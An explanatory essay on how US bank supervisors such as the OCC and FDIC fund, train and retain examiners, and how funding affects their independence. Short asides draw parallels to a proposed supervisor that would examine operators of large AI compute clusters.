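# How examination workforces are funded, staffed and kept independent, from bank supervision to compute

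## What bank examiners do and who pays for them

Bank supervision is a public agency's continuing oversight of individual banks. It differs from rule-writing, which applies to all banks at once. Supervisors assess whether each bank is sound, whether it obeys the law and whether its managers understand the risks they run. Bank examiners do most of this work. They carry out examinations, which are structured inspections of a bank's records, systems and management, and report their findings to the bank's board.

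In the US, three federal agencies share bank supervision with the states. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter, or licence to operate. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. The OCC alone has more than 2,500 examiners. Recruits need years of training to become commissioned examiners, who have passed their agency's tests and may lead examinations and sign reports.

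The obvious sources of funding for bank examiners are the banks they judge and politicians, who would rather not see a bank in their district fail. Most of the trouble over funding comes from the choice between the two.

### One examination, from the first call to the letter

A state-chartered bank with $4 billion in assets that is outside the Federal Reserve System has the FDIC as its federal supervisor. Under the FDIC's examination manual, a supervisor contacts the bank's management before anyone visits and sends out preliminary scripts, on information technology among other subjects, that help plan the examination around the bank's business model, risk profile and complexity. The supervisor also asks who at the bank handles money-laundering controls, IT and any trust business. Entering the start date in the FDIC's database then opens the document request list and the examiners' working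 papers.

Examiners can request a lot of material in advance. For the FDIC's separate examinations on consumer law, *Pre-Examination Planning* (2009) pairs a list of documents with a request for an electronic download of the bank's data. The examiner-in-charge, who leads the work at one bank and is responsible for its conclusions, uses the material to decide which work to do at the bank and which to do off-site, where much of the reading happens. PCBB (2019), a company that sells services to community banks, advised its readers to have ready their internal reports, written policies, independent audits and method for estimating loan losses, and if possible their credit and investment files.

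The team spends much of its time on loans. According to the OCC, as reported in STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026), a full-scope examination generally concentrates on the competence of management, the quality of the bank's assets (especially loans) and compliance with federal rules. Examiners cannot read every loan file in a $4 billion bank, so they take a sample, typically the largest exposures, loans already past due, loans to the bank's own directors and officers, and some recent loans from whichever line has grown fastest. For each file they check whether the borrower's income covers the payments, what the collateral would sell for, and whether the bank's internal grade for the loan is believable. They give a loan with a serious weakness an adverse grade of substandard, doubtful or, at worst, loss. If they mark down many loans that the bank had graded as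 good, the bank's own grading has failed, and the loans outside the sample become suspect as well.

Examiners then raise their doubts with the loan officers, who sometimes have an explanation that isn't in the file. Other meetings cover strategy, budget and problems left over from the previous examination. Interviews reveal things that documents cannot, such as whether the head of lending can explain the limits in a policy she signed.

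Examiners use their findings to give the bank a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, then set a composite score by judgement rather than by averaging. The system dates from 1979, and revisions in 1996 added the sixth component, according to the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2004). The same revisions made the quality of risk management part of the management score.

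The examination closes with a meeting and a written report. Examiners communicate defects that the bank has to fix as "matters requiring attention" (MRAs). In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule, set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that limits MRAs to two situations. One is a violation of banking law. The other is a practice contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so, or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners may still mention a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", which management is free to ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe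 or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026. Commenters disagreed about what examiners are for. Supporters complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff spent more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents answered that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that in 2008 written rules had failed to keep up with what banks were doing. In the preamble (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies criticized opponents for not demonstrating this link, but rejected it based on their own "supervisory experience" without demonstrating their view either. They also cited the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as a reason to concentrate on material financial risk. Under the rule, an examiner who finds sloppy controls at a profitable bank will have a harder time compelling it to change.

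### How often examiners come

Banks normally have a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and well rated. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, as Congress had required in a housing act. The $4 billion bank therefore qualifies for the first time, if it meets the other conditions. Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) lists the conditions for banks under the Federal Reserve. The bank must be well capitalised, be rated 1 or 2 both overall and for management, have no formal enforcement order outstanding and satisfy restrictions on recent changes of control. The supervisor may still examine a bank sooner if it sees reason to.

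The agencies estimate that 188 more banks may qualify for the longer cycle. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*, splits them into 95 under the FDIC, 50 under the OCC and 43 under the Federal Reserve, and puts the total number of eligible institutions at 4,016. If all 188 moved to the longer cycle, the agencies would examine about 125 of them a year instead of 188, a modest saving in examiners' time. But a bank in decline may go up to six months longer before examiners return. The agencies said in their joint release, the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026), that off-site monitoring would continue between visits. Examiners would analyze the financial reports that banks file each quarter, which works as long as the reports are accurate.

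The OCC has gone further with the community banks it supervises. According to American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks*, since 1 January 2026 it has dropped every examination requirement set by its own policy rather than by statute, and its examiners set the scope and frequency of their work by each bank's size, complexity and risk.

At the largest banks, supervisors replace periodic visits with resident examiners, who work on one bank continuously, often at desks in its buildings. The team runs a series of narrower examinations through the year, on subjects such as trading risk or the models that set capital, and combines the findings into the annual rating. Between examinations, it reads internal risk reports and meets with executives every week. In its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the Federal Reserve told staff to use relatively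 more resources on large, complex and systemically important firms and relatively fewer on the rest. A resident examiner learns more about how a bank works than a team that visits every 18 months can, but she also comes to know its managers well and may depend on their goodwill to get her questions answered.

### Four ways to pay

The most direct method is to bill the supervised firms. The OCC is funded almost entirely by assessments, which are compulsory periodic fees usually scaled to a firm's size. Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007), in *Who pays for banking supervision?*, found that Sweden instead divided the cost mainly by the time its supervisor spent on each category of institution. Slovenia charged an annual fee on risk-weighted assets, and banks paid a further penalty based on examiners' hours if an on-site examination found irregularities.

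Deposit insurance premiums are the second source. Insured US banks pay the FDIC a quarterly premium, and riskier banks pay a higher rate. The premiums go into a fund that covers the FDIC's running costs, including its examiners. The money still comes from banks, but the incentive differs from that of a plain fee, because the same fund also covers the losses when examiners miss problems and a bank fails.

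A central bank can instead pay examiners out of its own income. It earns interest on the assets it holds against the money it issues, a profit called seigniorage, and normally hands the surplus to the treasury. When the Federal Reserve spends some of that income on examiners, taxpayers bear the cost through a smaller surplus, and Congress does not vote on the spending. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve has also had to charge large bank holding companies (generally those with $100 billion or more in assets) for the cost of supervising them. It passes the proceeds to the Treasury and cannot spend them, so the charge moves the cost from taxpayers to large banks without giving the Federal Reserve a financial reason to please them.

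The last funding source is appropriations, money that a legislature votes to give an agency, usually each year. None of the three federal bank supervisors in the US relies on them to pay its examiners. Japan's Financial Services Agency did at the time of the 2007 comparison, when all its money came from the central government's budget.

### Who uses which model

Masciandaro and colleagues classified 90 supervisors, one per country, by whether the public, the industry or both paid for them. They drew on existing databases and 20 replies to their own questionnaire.

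| Supervisor | Public money | Mixed | Industry money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 48 | 3 | 2 | 53 |
| Separate agency | 8 | 6 | 23 | 37 |

The central-bank row follows the paper's list of countries because the figure in its text, 30 publicly funded central banks out of 35, does not bring the total to 90. The list does, although it repeats one country code. These inconsistencies don't change the overall pattern that central banks mostly run on public money and separate agencies mostly on levies.

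More strangely, the US appears among the central banks that the public pays for, although banks fund both the OCC and the FDIC. Each country gets only one entry, which cannot represent all three US supervisors. Germany has two supervisors, and the researchers counted only the one they judged more important.

Their explanation for the pattern is that a central bank already has seigniorage, so nobody needs to design a way of paying for supervision, and the cost becomes part of the bank's general expenses. A separate agency has no such income and must bill the industry or ask the legislature for money. They call the choice of funding "a casual one", made without much thought for incentives. In the published version of the study, Masciandaro and colleagues tested other explanations. Public funding was more likely where banks dominate the financial system, and European supervisors tended to rely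 on levies. They found no general evidence that politics, the size of the economy, its level of development or its legal tradition made a difference. Over time, funding shifted towards industry money. The Netherlands, for example, began in 2004 to replace full public funding with a mixture of public and industry money.

None of this shows whether the source of money changes what examiners conclude. The researchers left that question to later work.

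### Independence from banks and independence from politicians

Regulatory capture occurs when a supervisor gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. In banking, capture might lead to softer capital requirements, favourable accounting rules or forbearance, which means leaving a weak bank alone in the hope that it recovers. Politicians may also press a supervisor to keep a failing bank open, because closing it hurts depositors, who vote. Industry and political pressure can work in the same direction, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards.

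A supervisor therefore needs independence from the industry and from politicians, and the way it is funded affects both. Masciandaro and colleagues describe this in terms of vetoes, since whoever can withhold the money can block the work. An annual appropriation gives that power to the legislature. A levy on banks weakens the legislature's control but makes the supervisor depend on the banks for money. The banks then have a reason to complain about every increase and, if the law lets them switch supervisors, a way to take their fees elsewhere. Levies also work less well in a downturn, when banks need more supervision and have less money to pay for it. A reserve built up in good years would help.

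The trade-off is less stark in practice, because whoever pays for supervision need not set its budget. Swedish banks paid for their supervisor, but parliament decided its budget on the government's proposal. The industry also paid for Britain's Financial Services Authority, but the agency set its own budget. The two agencies would look identical in the table above, although their relationships with politicians were very different. A central bank that pays for supervision from its own income faces neither an industry nor a political veto over that funding, but hardly anyone outside can see what supervision costs.

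Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor, who studied financial crises in developing countries, concluded that political interference was the main danger to supervisors. Masciandaro and colleagues doubt that this applies to rich countries. They suggest that a levy is less attractive where banks are a well-organised lobby, and public money is less attractive where checks on politicians are weak. That seems right to me, but it covers only the agency's budget. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank has a personal reason to be lenient, whoever pays her salary.

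A compute supervisor, a proposed public agency that would license and examine operators of large accelerator clusters, would face the same choices as a bank supervisor. These clusters link many AI chips by a fast network so that the chips can work on one job. Examiners would inspect the clusters to establish how many chips an operator has and how they connect. They would examine the scheduler, the software that decides which user's job runs on which machines and keeps a log. They would also test customer screening, the operator's checks on who its customers are, who owns them and what they will use the computing for. A scheduler's log, like a loan book, is too long to read in full, so examiners would have to sample it, and they would need to know the software well enough to notice missing entries.

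## The US national bank supervisor, funded by the banks it examines

The OCC charges every bank it supervises an assessment twice a year. These assessments bring in about 94% of its money, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. The rest comes from interest on Treasury securities and some smaller sources. Congress appropriates no money for the OCC. Under US law the OCC's funds do not count as appropriated or government money, and the Comptroller, who heads the agency, has sole authority over how to spend them.

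In September 2025 the OCC supervised 961 national banks and federal savings institutions, plus 49 US branches and agencies of foreign banks. Together they held about $16.7 trillion in assets. The savings institutions mainly make home loans.

### How the OCC calculates a bill

A bank's bill depends mainly on its total assets. The OCC divides assets into eleven size brackets and charges a lower marginal rate in each higher one. Between $2 million and $20 million, each extra $100,000 of assets adds about $8.24 to a half-yearly bill. Above $250 billion, it adds about $2.74. Large banks therefore pay less per dollar of assets, though far more in total. The amounts below come from applying the 2026 schedule in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) to banks of five sizes.

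| Total assets | Each half-year | Full year | Full year, per $100,000 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $13,132 | $26,264 | $13.13 |
| $1 billion | $46,020 | $92,040 | $9.20 |
| $10 billion | $346,003 | $692,006 | $6.92 |
| $250 billion | $7,031,393 | $14,062,786 | $5.63 |
| $3 trillion | $82,510,643 | $165,021,286 | $5.50 |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists the size brackets for bank assessments but has the letters X and Y in place of the amounts and rates. The Comptroller sets those by notice, and can raise or cut every bank's bill without a new regulation or a vote in Congress.

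The OCC takes the asset figure from the financial reports that banks file for 31 December and 30 June. It withdraws payment from each bank's account on 31 March and 30 September, after at least seven business days' notice. Each payment covers the six months that began on 1 January or 1 July.

When one company owns several national banks, the largest pays the full assessment and the others get a 12% discount. The OCC also adds a surcharge for banks in poor condition because, it says, they take more work to supervise. The surcharge is 50% for banks with a composite CAMELS rating of 3 and 100% for those rated 4 or 5, and it applies only to the part of the assessment that comes from the first $250 billion of assets.

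The OCC charges by the hour only for special examinations and investigations, at $137, so an examiner who spends three more weeks on a bank's loan files in an ordinary examination normally earns the agency nothing extra. Sweden's method, which divided costs by the time spent on each category of institution, at least linked effort to income.

### What one bank pays in a good year and a bad one

A bank with $10 billion in assets falls in the $6 billion to $20 billion bracket, where the half-yearly charge is $226,287 plus 0.000029929 of assets above $6 billion. That rate adds $119,716 on the bank's other $4 billion, so it owes $346,003 for the half-year, or $692,006 for a full year if its assets stay the same.

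Suppose examiners downgrade the bank from 2 to 3 in April. The OCC based the March bill on the rating on 31 December, so the surcharge first applies in September, when the bank pays $519,005. If the bank were still rated 3 throughout the following year and the schedule did not change, it would pay $1,038,009 that year. At a rating of 4 or 5, it would pay $1,384,012.

A bank can also leave OCC supervision, usually by switching to a state charter or merging into a state-chartered bank. If it leaves between 1 January and 30 March, it gets back half of its assessment for that half-year. If it leaves in April, May or June, it gets no refund but does not owe the assessment for the period starting in July.

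| The $10 billion bank in 2026 | First half-year | Second half-year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rating of 2 | $346,003 | $346,003 | $692,006 |
| Downgraded to 3 in April | $346,003 | $519,005 | $865,008 |
| Leaves in February | $173,002 | $0 | $173,002 |
| Leaves in May | $346,003 | $0 | $346,003 |

A downgrade therefore raises the OCC's income from a bank, but it may also make the bank more likely to leave, which would end that income. Over one year, a downgrade to 3 that lasts throughout raises the OCC's expected income unless it creates more than a one-in-three chance that the bank will leave at once, because the normal bill is two-thirds of the $1,038,009 charged with the surcharge. Over ten years, with the surcharge applying only in the first, a chance of about 5% is enough to cancel the gain.

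Even that comparison overstates what the OCC gains from the surcharge. If the surcharge only covers the extra work that a weak bank requires, as the OCC intends, the agency gains no money on balance from a downgrade, and its only remaining financial incentive is to avoid losing the bank. The OCC would save the cost of examining a bank that left, but it would lose the fee faster than it could cut examiners or offices.

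How much assessment income could influence a rating depends on the size of the bank. The $10 billion bank pays about 0.06% of the $1.09 billion that the OCC expects from assessments in fiscal 2026, and it's hard to imagine anyone softening a rating to keep it. A $3 trillion bank would pay about 15%. Downgrading that bank to a 3 would raise its bill by only 4%, or $7 million a year, while its departure would cost the OCC $165 million a year. The increase is small because the surcharge applies only to the first $250 billion of assets. It was even smaller for the largest banks before the OCC (2024) raised that cap from $40 billion for 2025.

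Any pressure from fees should therefore show up in the supervision of the few largest banks. It would also reach the agency's leaders before its examiners, whose pay doesn't depend on which banks stay. Leaving can also be difficult, because since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a national bank under a formal enforcement order has generally had to resolve the problem, or satisfy its current supervisor that it will, before converting to a state charter.

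### Lower fees, fewer staff and a large reserve

The OCC changed its fee rates twice in 2025. In January it raised the marginal rate on assets above $40 billion by 16% and the other rates by 2.65%, for inflation. In August, after a change of administration, it issued an interim fee notice that cut the rates by 30% on assets up to $40 billion and by 22% above that, starting with the September payment. Rates are now about 28% lower than in 2024 for assets under $40 billion and about 10% lower for assets over it. The August cut was the fifth decrease since 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association.

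The September cut lowered the $10 billion bank's half-yearly bills by roughly $148,000 each. The OCC also lowered its hourly fee for special examinations from $176 to $137 and attributed that reduction to savings at the agency.

Pay and benefits made up 74% of the OCC's spending in fiscal 2025. Its staff held steady at about 3,480 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year) from 2021 to 2023, rose to 3,618 in 2024 and fell to 3,482 in 2025. The OCC expects 2,767 FTE in 2026, a drop of about a fifth, and 2,754 in 2027. If the assets it supervises stay the same, the 2026 drop will raise assets per FTE from $4.8 billion to about $6 billion.

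Examiners probably account for many of the staff losses, but this can't be confirmed from the budget. The OCC assigns 3,090 FTE to supervision in 2025 and 2,455 in 2026, which is 89% of the total in both years. The shares for rule-writing and chartering also barely change, which suggests that the agency split its 2026 total in the previous year's proportions rather than counting who had left. The earlier figure of more than 2,500 examiners now looks out of date, since the 2,455 FTE for supervision includes support staff.

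The OCC's spending suggests that a two-year programme of paid departures helps explain the fall in staff numbers. In 2025 the agency spent $46.4 million on benefits for former personnel, a budget category that covers severance and payments to people who agree to leave. It expects to spend another $34.2 million in 2026 and only $0.3 million in 2027. These amounts do not show how many people wanted to go.

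The agency's leaders had also reduced the work. The first of their four priorities for 2026 and 2027 is "reducing regulatory burden", and they have dropped the fixed examination requirements that the OCC's own policy set for community banks. The FDIC has also lost staff, so the causes are unlikely to be specific to the OCC or the way it is funded.

A shortage of money does not explain the fall. At the end of fiscal 2025 the OCC had an unspent balance of about $1.76 billion, enough for almost a year and a half at the spending rate planned for 2026. It expects to take in $1.17 billion and spend $1.20 billion in 2026, and will cover the $36 million gap from the balance. It expects a small surplus in 2027.

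Fee funding protected the OCC from a vote in Congress, but it did not keep the workforce stable when the agency's leaders wanted a smaller one. An agency funded by appropriations would at least have had to defend the cut, or resist it, in public budget hearings. *No changes for ‘26 assessment rates at OCC* (Reg Report, 2025) reports that the OCC told banks its 2026 rates would still pay for a well-trained staff. That may be true, since the reserve could pay for more training than the agency now plans. But a staff that has shrunk by a fifth may not be able to release enough experienced examiners to train new ones.

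The reserve does weaken the threat of departure, so the OCC can risk offending a bank that pays large fees. It could cover the loss of a $3 trillion bank's $165 million annual payment for more than ten years, even if the OCC cut no costs. The OCC also expects interest on the reserve to bring in $58 million in 2026, or 5% of its income. But banks can point to the balance whenever they ask for lower fees.

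The OCC published its 2026 fee notice on 1 December 2025, so the 2027 notice is due in December 2026. It will be the first since the OCC submitted a budget with a fifth fewer staff. In that budget, the OCC assumed that assessments would stay flat at $1.09 billion, but warned that the Comptroller had not yet approved the rates and might adjust them. A further cut in fees would suggest that the OCC's leaders regard the smaller workforce as permanent.

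### Banks that choose their supervisor

A bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, and state charters are usually cheaper for small banks. State banking departments charge a fee, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not bill state banks for on-site examinations. The $4 billion bank described earlier would pay the OCC about $312,000 a year if it took a national charter. National banks also pay deposit insurance premiums, which support the FDIC's examiners, so they help pay for their state-chartered competitors' supervision in addition to paying for their own.

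Large banks still have reasons to prefer the OCC, such as not having to deal with a separate supervisor in each state where they have branches. But they do sometimes change charters. Chase Manhattan switched to a state charter in 1995, and its successor JPMorgan Chase returned to a national one in 2004.

Defenders of this competition think that a choice of supervisors protects banks from unreasonable ones and helps get rid of pointless rules. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "competition for laxity". Both effects could be real, and evidence that a bank left because its supervisor was strict rarely becomes public.

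One exception is Countrywide Financial, a very large mortgage lender that became a savings institution in 2007 and so moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that then supervised such firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attributes the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Countrywide expected the OTS to be more lenient, and the OTS gained a large source of fees.

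Like the OCC, the OTS depended on assessments, but it was much smaller and relied heavily on a few very large institutions. One was Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets and was the sixth-largest US bank when it failed in 2008, still the largest bank failure in US history. A bank of that size would pay the OCC about $16.8 million a year at 2026 rates, or 1.5% of the OCC's assessments. The OTS got a far greater share of its assessments from its largest institution. A congressional investigation put much of the blame for the failure on delayed corrective action while the OTS and the FDIC disagreed about the bank. If JPMorgan Chase had not bought Washington Mutual's assets, the failure would have exhausted the deposit insurance fund.

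Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the OCC took over its federal savings institutions in July 2011. The OCC supervised them more strictly, although it was also funded by fees, which suggests that fee funding alone does not make a supervisor lenient. An agency is in a much weaker position when it has few payers and they can switch to another supervisor than when it has 961 banks and a reserve. A compute supervisor would resemble the OTS in having few payers, because only a few companies run the largest accelerator clusters.

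### Do fees buy leniency?

It's hard to tell from ratings alone whether fee funding makes supervisors lenient. If fee-funded supervisors gave better ratings than others, they might be lenient, or sounder banks might have chosen them. A useful test needs fees or supervisors to change for reasons unrelated to a bank's condition.

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) addressed this question using US banks. It has remained a working paper for years, and *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cites a version dated 2017. The published evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who had an unusually good way to compare supervisors, although they did not set out to study fees.

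The researchers relied on a 1994 law meant to cut paperwork. State-chartered banks had been facing both federal and state examinations, and the law let federal and state supervisors take turns instead. The turns followed a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare the ratings the same bank received from its state department and from either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Their data ran from 1996 to 2010.

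Federal and state examiners examined the banks about equally often, but federal examiners were tougher. They made 62% of the downgrades in the sample and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. When a bank passed from state to federal examiners, its rating worsened on average by about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion.

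Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Lending growth did not change, although critics of strict supervision usually complain that it restricts credit. Some banks began to adjust their profits and bad-loan figures in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. If they did so because the federal examiners were tougher, the true difference between the two sets of examiners is probably larger than the difference in ratings.

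Because a tougher rating isn't always a better one, Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks later. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past rating gap was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood of falling to a rating of 4 or 5. This supports the view that state examiners were late to act on real problems, but the researchers concede that they can't prove causation because lenient supervisors weren't assigned to states at random.

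They also checked whether alternating examiners might be a sensible division of labour, with a light check one year and a thorough one the next. State examiners often reversed federal downgrades, which examiners doing a light check would have no reason to do. State-chartered banks' ratings also improved after the alternation began, relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions, where little had changed.

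Fees are one possible reason for the states' leniency. State departments charged banks for supervision, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not charge for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on fees, so they used bank size as a substitute, because state fees rise with assets. State examiners were more lenient toward larger banks, and the gap between federal and state ratings was about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger.

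That result fits the claim that fees buy leniency, but a comparison by bank size can't separate that explanation from others. Large banks employ more people and lend more in the state, which gives local officials a reason to keep them open. They are more complicated, so an examiner with little training may miss more. They can also spread the fixed cost of changing charters over more assets, which makes a threat to leave more believable. Some states also pay bank fees into a general fund, so the department that examines the bank may never receive them.

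Other evidence supports explanations based on local economic concerns and thin resources. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by around 50%, the largest effect in the study. A fall in house prices also widened it. State departments that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, rated banks more like the federal examiners did. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the budget relative to the assets supervised made a clear difference. For an agency that has just lost a fifth of its staff, the loss of experience may matter more than the drop in headcount, particularly if it was senior staff who took payments to leave.

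The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation. States with more convictions of officials did not have more lenient examiners, and neither did states where more examiners went on to jobs in finance. However, the abstract of an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), listed capture by the industry among the factors that could explain some of the differences between states. The published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective, where the 2013 draft stated that it did. The gap in ratings appears in every version, but the reasons for it are less certain.

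A larger difficulty is applying any of this to the OCC, which was not part of the comparison because national banks do not alternate between supervisors. The rotating banks were also mostly small, with an average of $160 million in assets or less in 1996, and had to have been rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination. Pressure from fees should be greatest at banks hundreds or thousands of times larger.

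Agarwal and colleagues also ran a broader comparison that included the OCC and the OTS. Before they allowed for fixed differences between banks, every federal supervisor looked tougher than the states. Afterward, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve still looked tougher, but the OCC and the OTS, the two federal agencies funded by assessments, were no longer statistically distinguishable from the fee-charging states.

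One would expect this pattern if fees softened judgement, and it deserves more attention than the researchers gave it. They had good reason not to draw a conclusion, though. For the OCC and the OTS, the comparison depends on banks that changed charter, and banks choose when to change. Countrywide, for example, moved because it expected different treatment. A bank that leaves the OCC just before its loans go bad would make the OCC look lenient and its next supervisor look strict.

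Comparing ratings of banks just below and just above $6 billion in assets is a possible way around the problem, but a weak test. The banks are much alike, but the OCC earns $35,174 each half-year from an extra billion dollars of assets below that line and $29,929 above it. If revenue affected ratings, examiners would treat the two groups slightly differently. But the difference in revenue is only about $5,200 per billion dollars, which an agency with a budget of $1.2 billion would hardly notice. Finding no difference in ratings would therefore be little evidence about banks that pay $165 million a year.

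The OCC measures its performance partly by the share of its banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2, which gives it another incentive toward leniency, separate from fees. Its target is 90%, and the share fell from 96% in 2021 to 93% in 2025. The OCC says it aims for ratings to reflect each bank's true condition, and a sound banking system would meet the target without lenient ratings. But if examiners downgraded about thirty more banks to a 3 or worse, the agency would miss its target, even if every downgrade were correct.

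## How the US deposit insurer trains, pays and loses its examiners

An agency that has lost a fifth of its staff can start hiring again within months, but its recruits won't be ready to lead examinations for years. The FDIC is a useful example of how long that takes and what it costs, because its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, has listed staffing among the agency's most serious problems since 2018. Banks can't escape the premiums that pay for FDIC examiners by changing their charters, yet the agency was losing young examiners quickly even before it cut its total staff by a fifth in 2025.

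### Hiring a trainee

The FDIC calls its trainee examiners financial institution specialists. In a vacancy notice from early 2025, it asked for a recent bachelor's degree in accounting, economics or a related subject. The degree had to include at least 24 semester hours of business, mathematics or economics courses, six of them in accounting. Applicants also needed good grades, such as an average of 2.95 out of 4. A year of graduate study or suitable work experience could replace some of these requirements.

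Applicants first rated themselves on a questionnaire. Those who scored 85 or more took a 25-minute automated writing test, and anyone who failed it was rejected and could not try again for six months. The FDIC then ranked the rest and invited the best candidates for each location to a video interview. A writing test is a sensible filter because examiners report their findings to a bank's directors in writing. The FDIC did not ask for any knowledge of computing.

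Successful candidates started on a one-year appointment, which the FDIC could make permanent, and had to agree to move to any office if asked. The interviews were scheduled for 12 February 2025, three weeks after the President froze federal hiring.

### Three and a half years to a commission

Trainees learn partly in classrooms and partly at banks. Their main school for analysis is the Financial Institution Analysis School, which all examiners take before they earn their commission, according to the FDIC's *Program Overview*. There they study a bank's ratios and interest-rate risk and how weakness in one CAMELS component affects the others, then defend their conclusions in writing and aloud. The FDIC's *Examiner Training Programs*, an archived list from 2017, also includes schools on loan analysis, managing assets and liabilities, and running an examination.

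During a bank examination, a trainee works under a more experienced examiner. She might start with liquidity, checking whether the bank could meet a run of withdrawals without selling assets at a loss. A senior colleague corrects her draft comments before they go into the examination report. Later she interviews bank staff and takes on harder areas, such as loans. The FDIC (2018) promised each trainee a personal coach and a pay rise at each training benchmark.

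Trainees have to learn on real banks, which carries some risk. The natural choice is a bank that looks safe, as Washington Federal Bank for Savings in Chicago did until its supervisor, the OCC, confirmed pervasive fraud there in 2017 and closed it. The Treasury's inspector general later criticised the OCC for relying on inexperienced examiners and trainees at a bank it had classed as low risk, according to Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* (2023).

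To earn a commission, a trainee must complete every benchmark and pass a test called the Technical Examination. She then moves up to grade 11 on the FDIC's pay scale. A trainee who doesn't earn a commission within 42 months loses her job.

FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024) puts the length of examiner training at about four years, while the 2025 and 2026 editions put it at about three. The FDIC's own figure is three and a half, which could be rounded to either. The programme may also have become shorter. In 2018 trainees spent their first year rotating through the agency's main functions, whereas the 2025 notice assigned them straight to a field office in the division that checks banks' soundness.

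The Inspector General put the cost of training one examiner at about $400,000 in 2023, Bank Director reported. Most of that is probably salary. At the current rate in Atlanta, four years of a trainee's starting pay comes to $287,000 before any rises, which leaves about $113,000 for benefits, travel and teaching. Trainees do some useful work for the FDIC, so the net cost is lower. But when a trainee resigns in her third year, often to join a bank, the FDIC loses most of its investment.

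### The OCC, the Federal Reserve and computer specialists

The other two federal bank supervisors also put their recruits through several years of courses and supervised fieldwork. Each has its own test.

| | FDIC | OCC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the examiner | The FDIC | The OCC | One of 12 regional Reserve Banks |
| Main test | Technical Examination | Uniform Commission Examination | Tests in the Examiner Commissioning Program |
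| Title after passing | Commissioned examiner | National bank examiner | Commissioned examiner |

After commissioning, examiners from all three agencies can take shared courses from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the supervisors. According to the FFIEC's *Examiner Education*, the council relies heavily on bankers, lawyers, accountants and consultants to teach them. These instructors know current practice better than most officials, but they also teach examiners what the industry considers normal, which examiners sometimes have to object to.

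FDIC examiners can specialise in information technology (IT) on top of their ordinary training. The FDIC's basic IT course lasted four and a half days in 2013, according to its *Risk Management Training Program*. Participants worked through case studies on a bank's information security and management of technology risk. The FDIC also ran a continuing IT programme for examiners who wanted to go further. It grades its IT experts as intermediate or advanced based on additional training and experience, but their commission as examiners is in banking.

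The advanced group appears to be tiny. The Inspector General reported that 31% of its members could retire in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. The smallest group that gives those percentages has 13 people, of whom four could retire in 2023 and nine by 2026. The actual group could be a multiple of that size, but the large jumps between years suggest that it isn't big. The percentages overstate likely departures, since FDIC staff have often kept working after becoming eligible to retire, but losing even three or four people from such a small group would still hurt the agency.

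The FDIC has already delayed technology examinations to carry out others. Banks rent much of their computing from outside firms, and the FDIC examines some of these firms under a regional programme. In December 2023 the Inspector General found that 53 of 71 such examinations had missed the FDIC's own timetable, 14 of them by more than three years. The main reason was a shortage of examiners, because the FDIC had assigned them to bank examinations required by law. The technology examinations have no legal deadline, which makes them easier to postpone.

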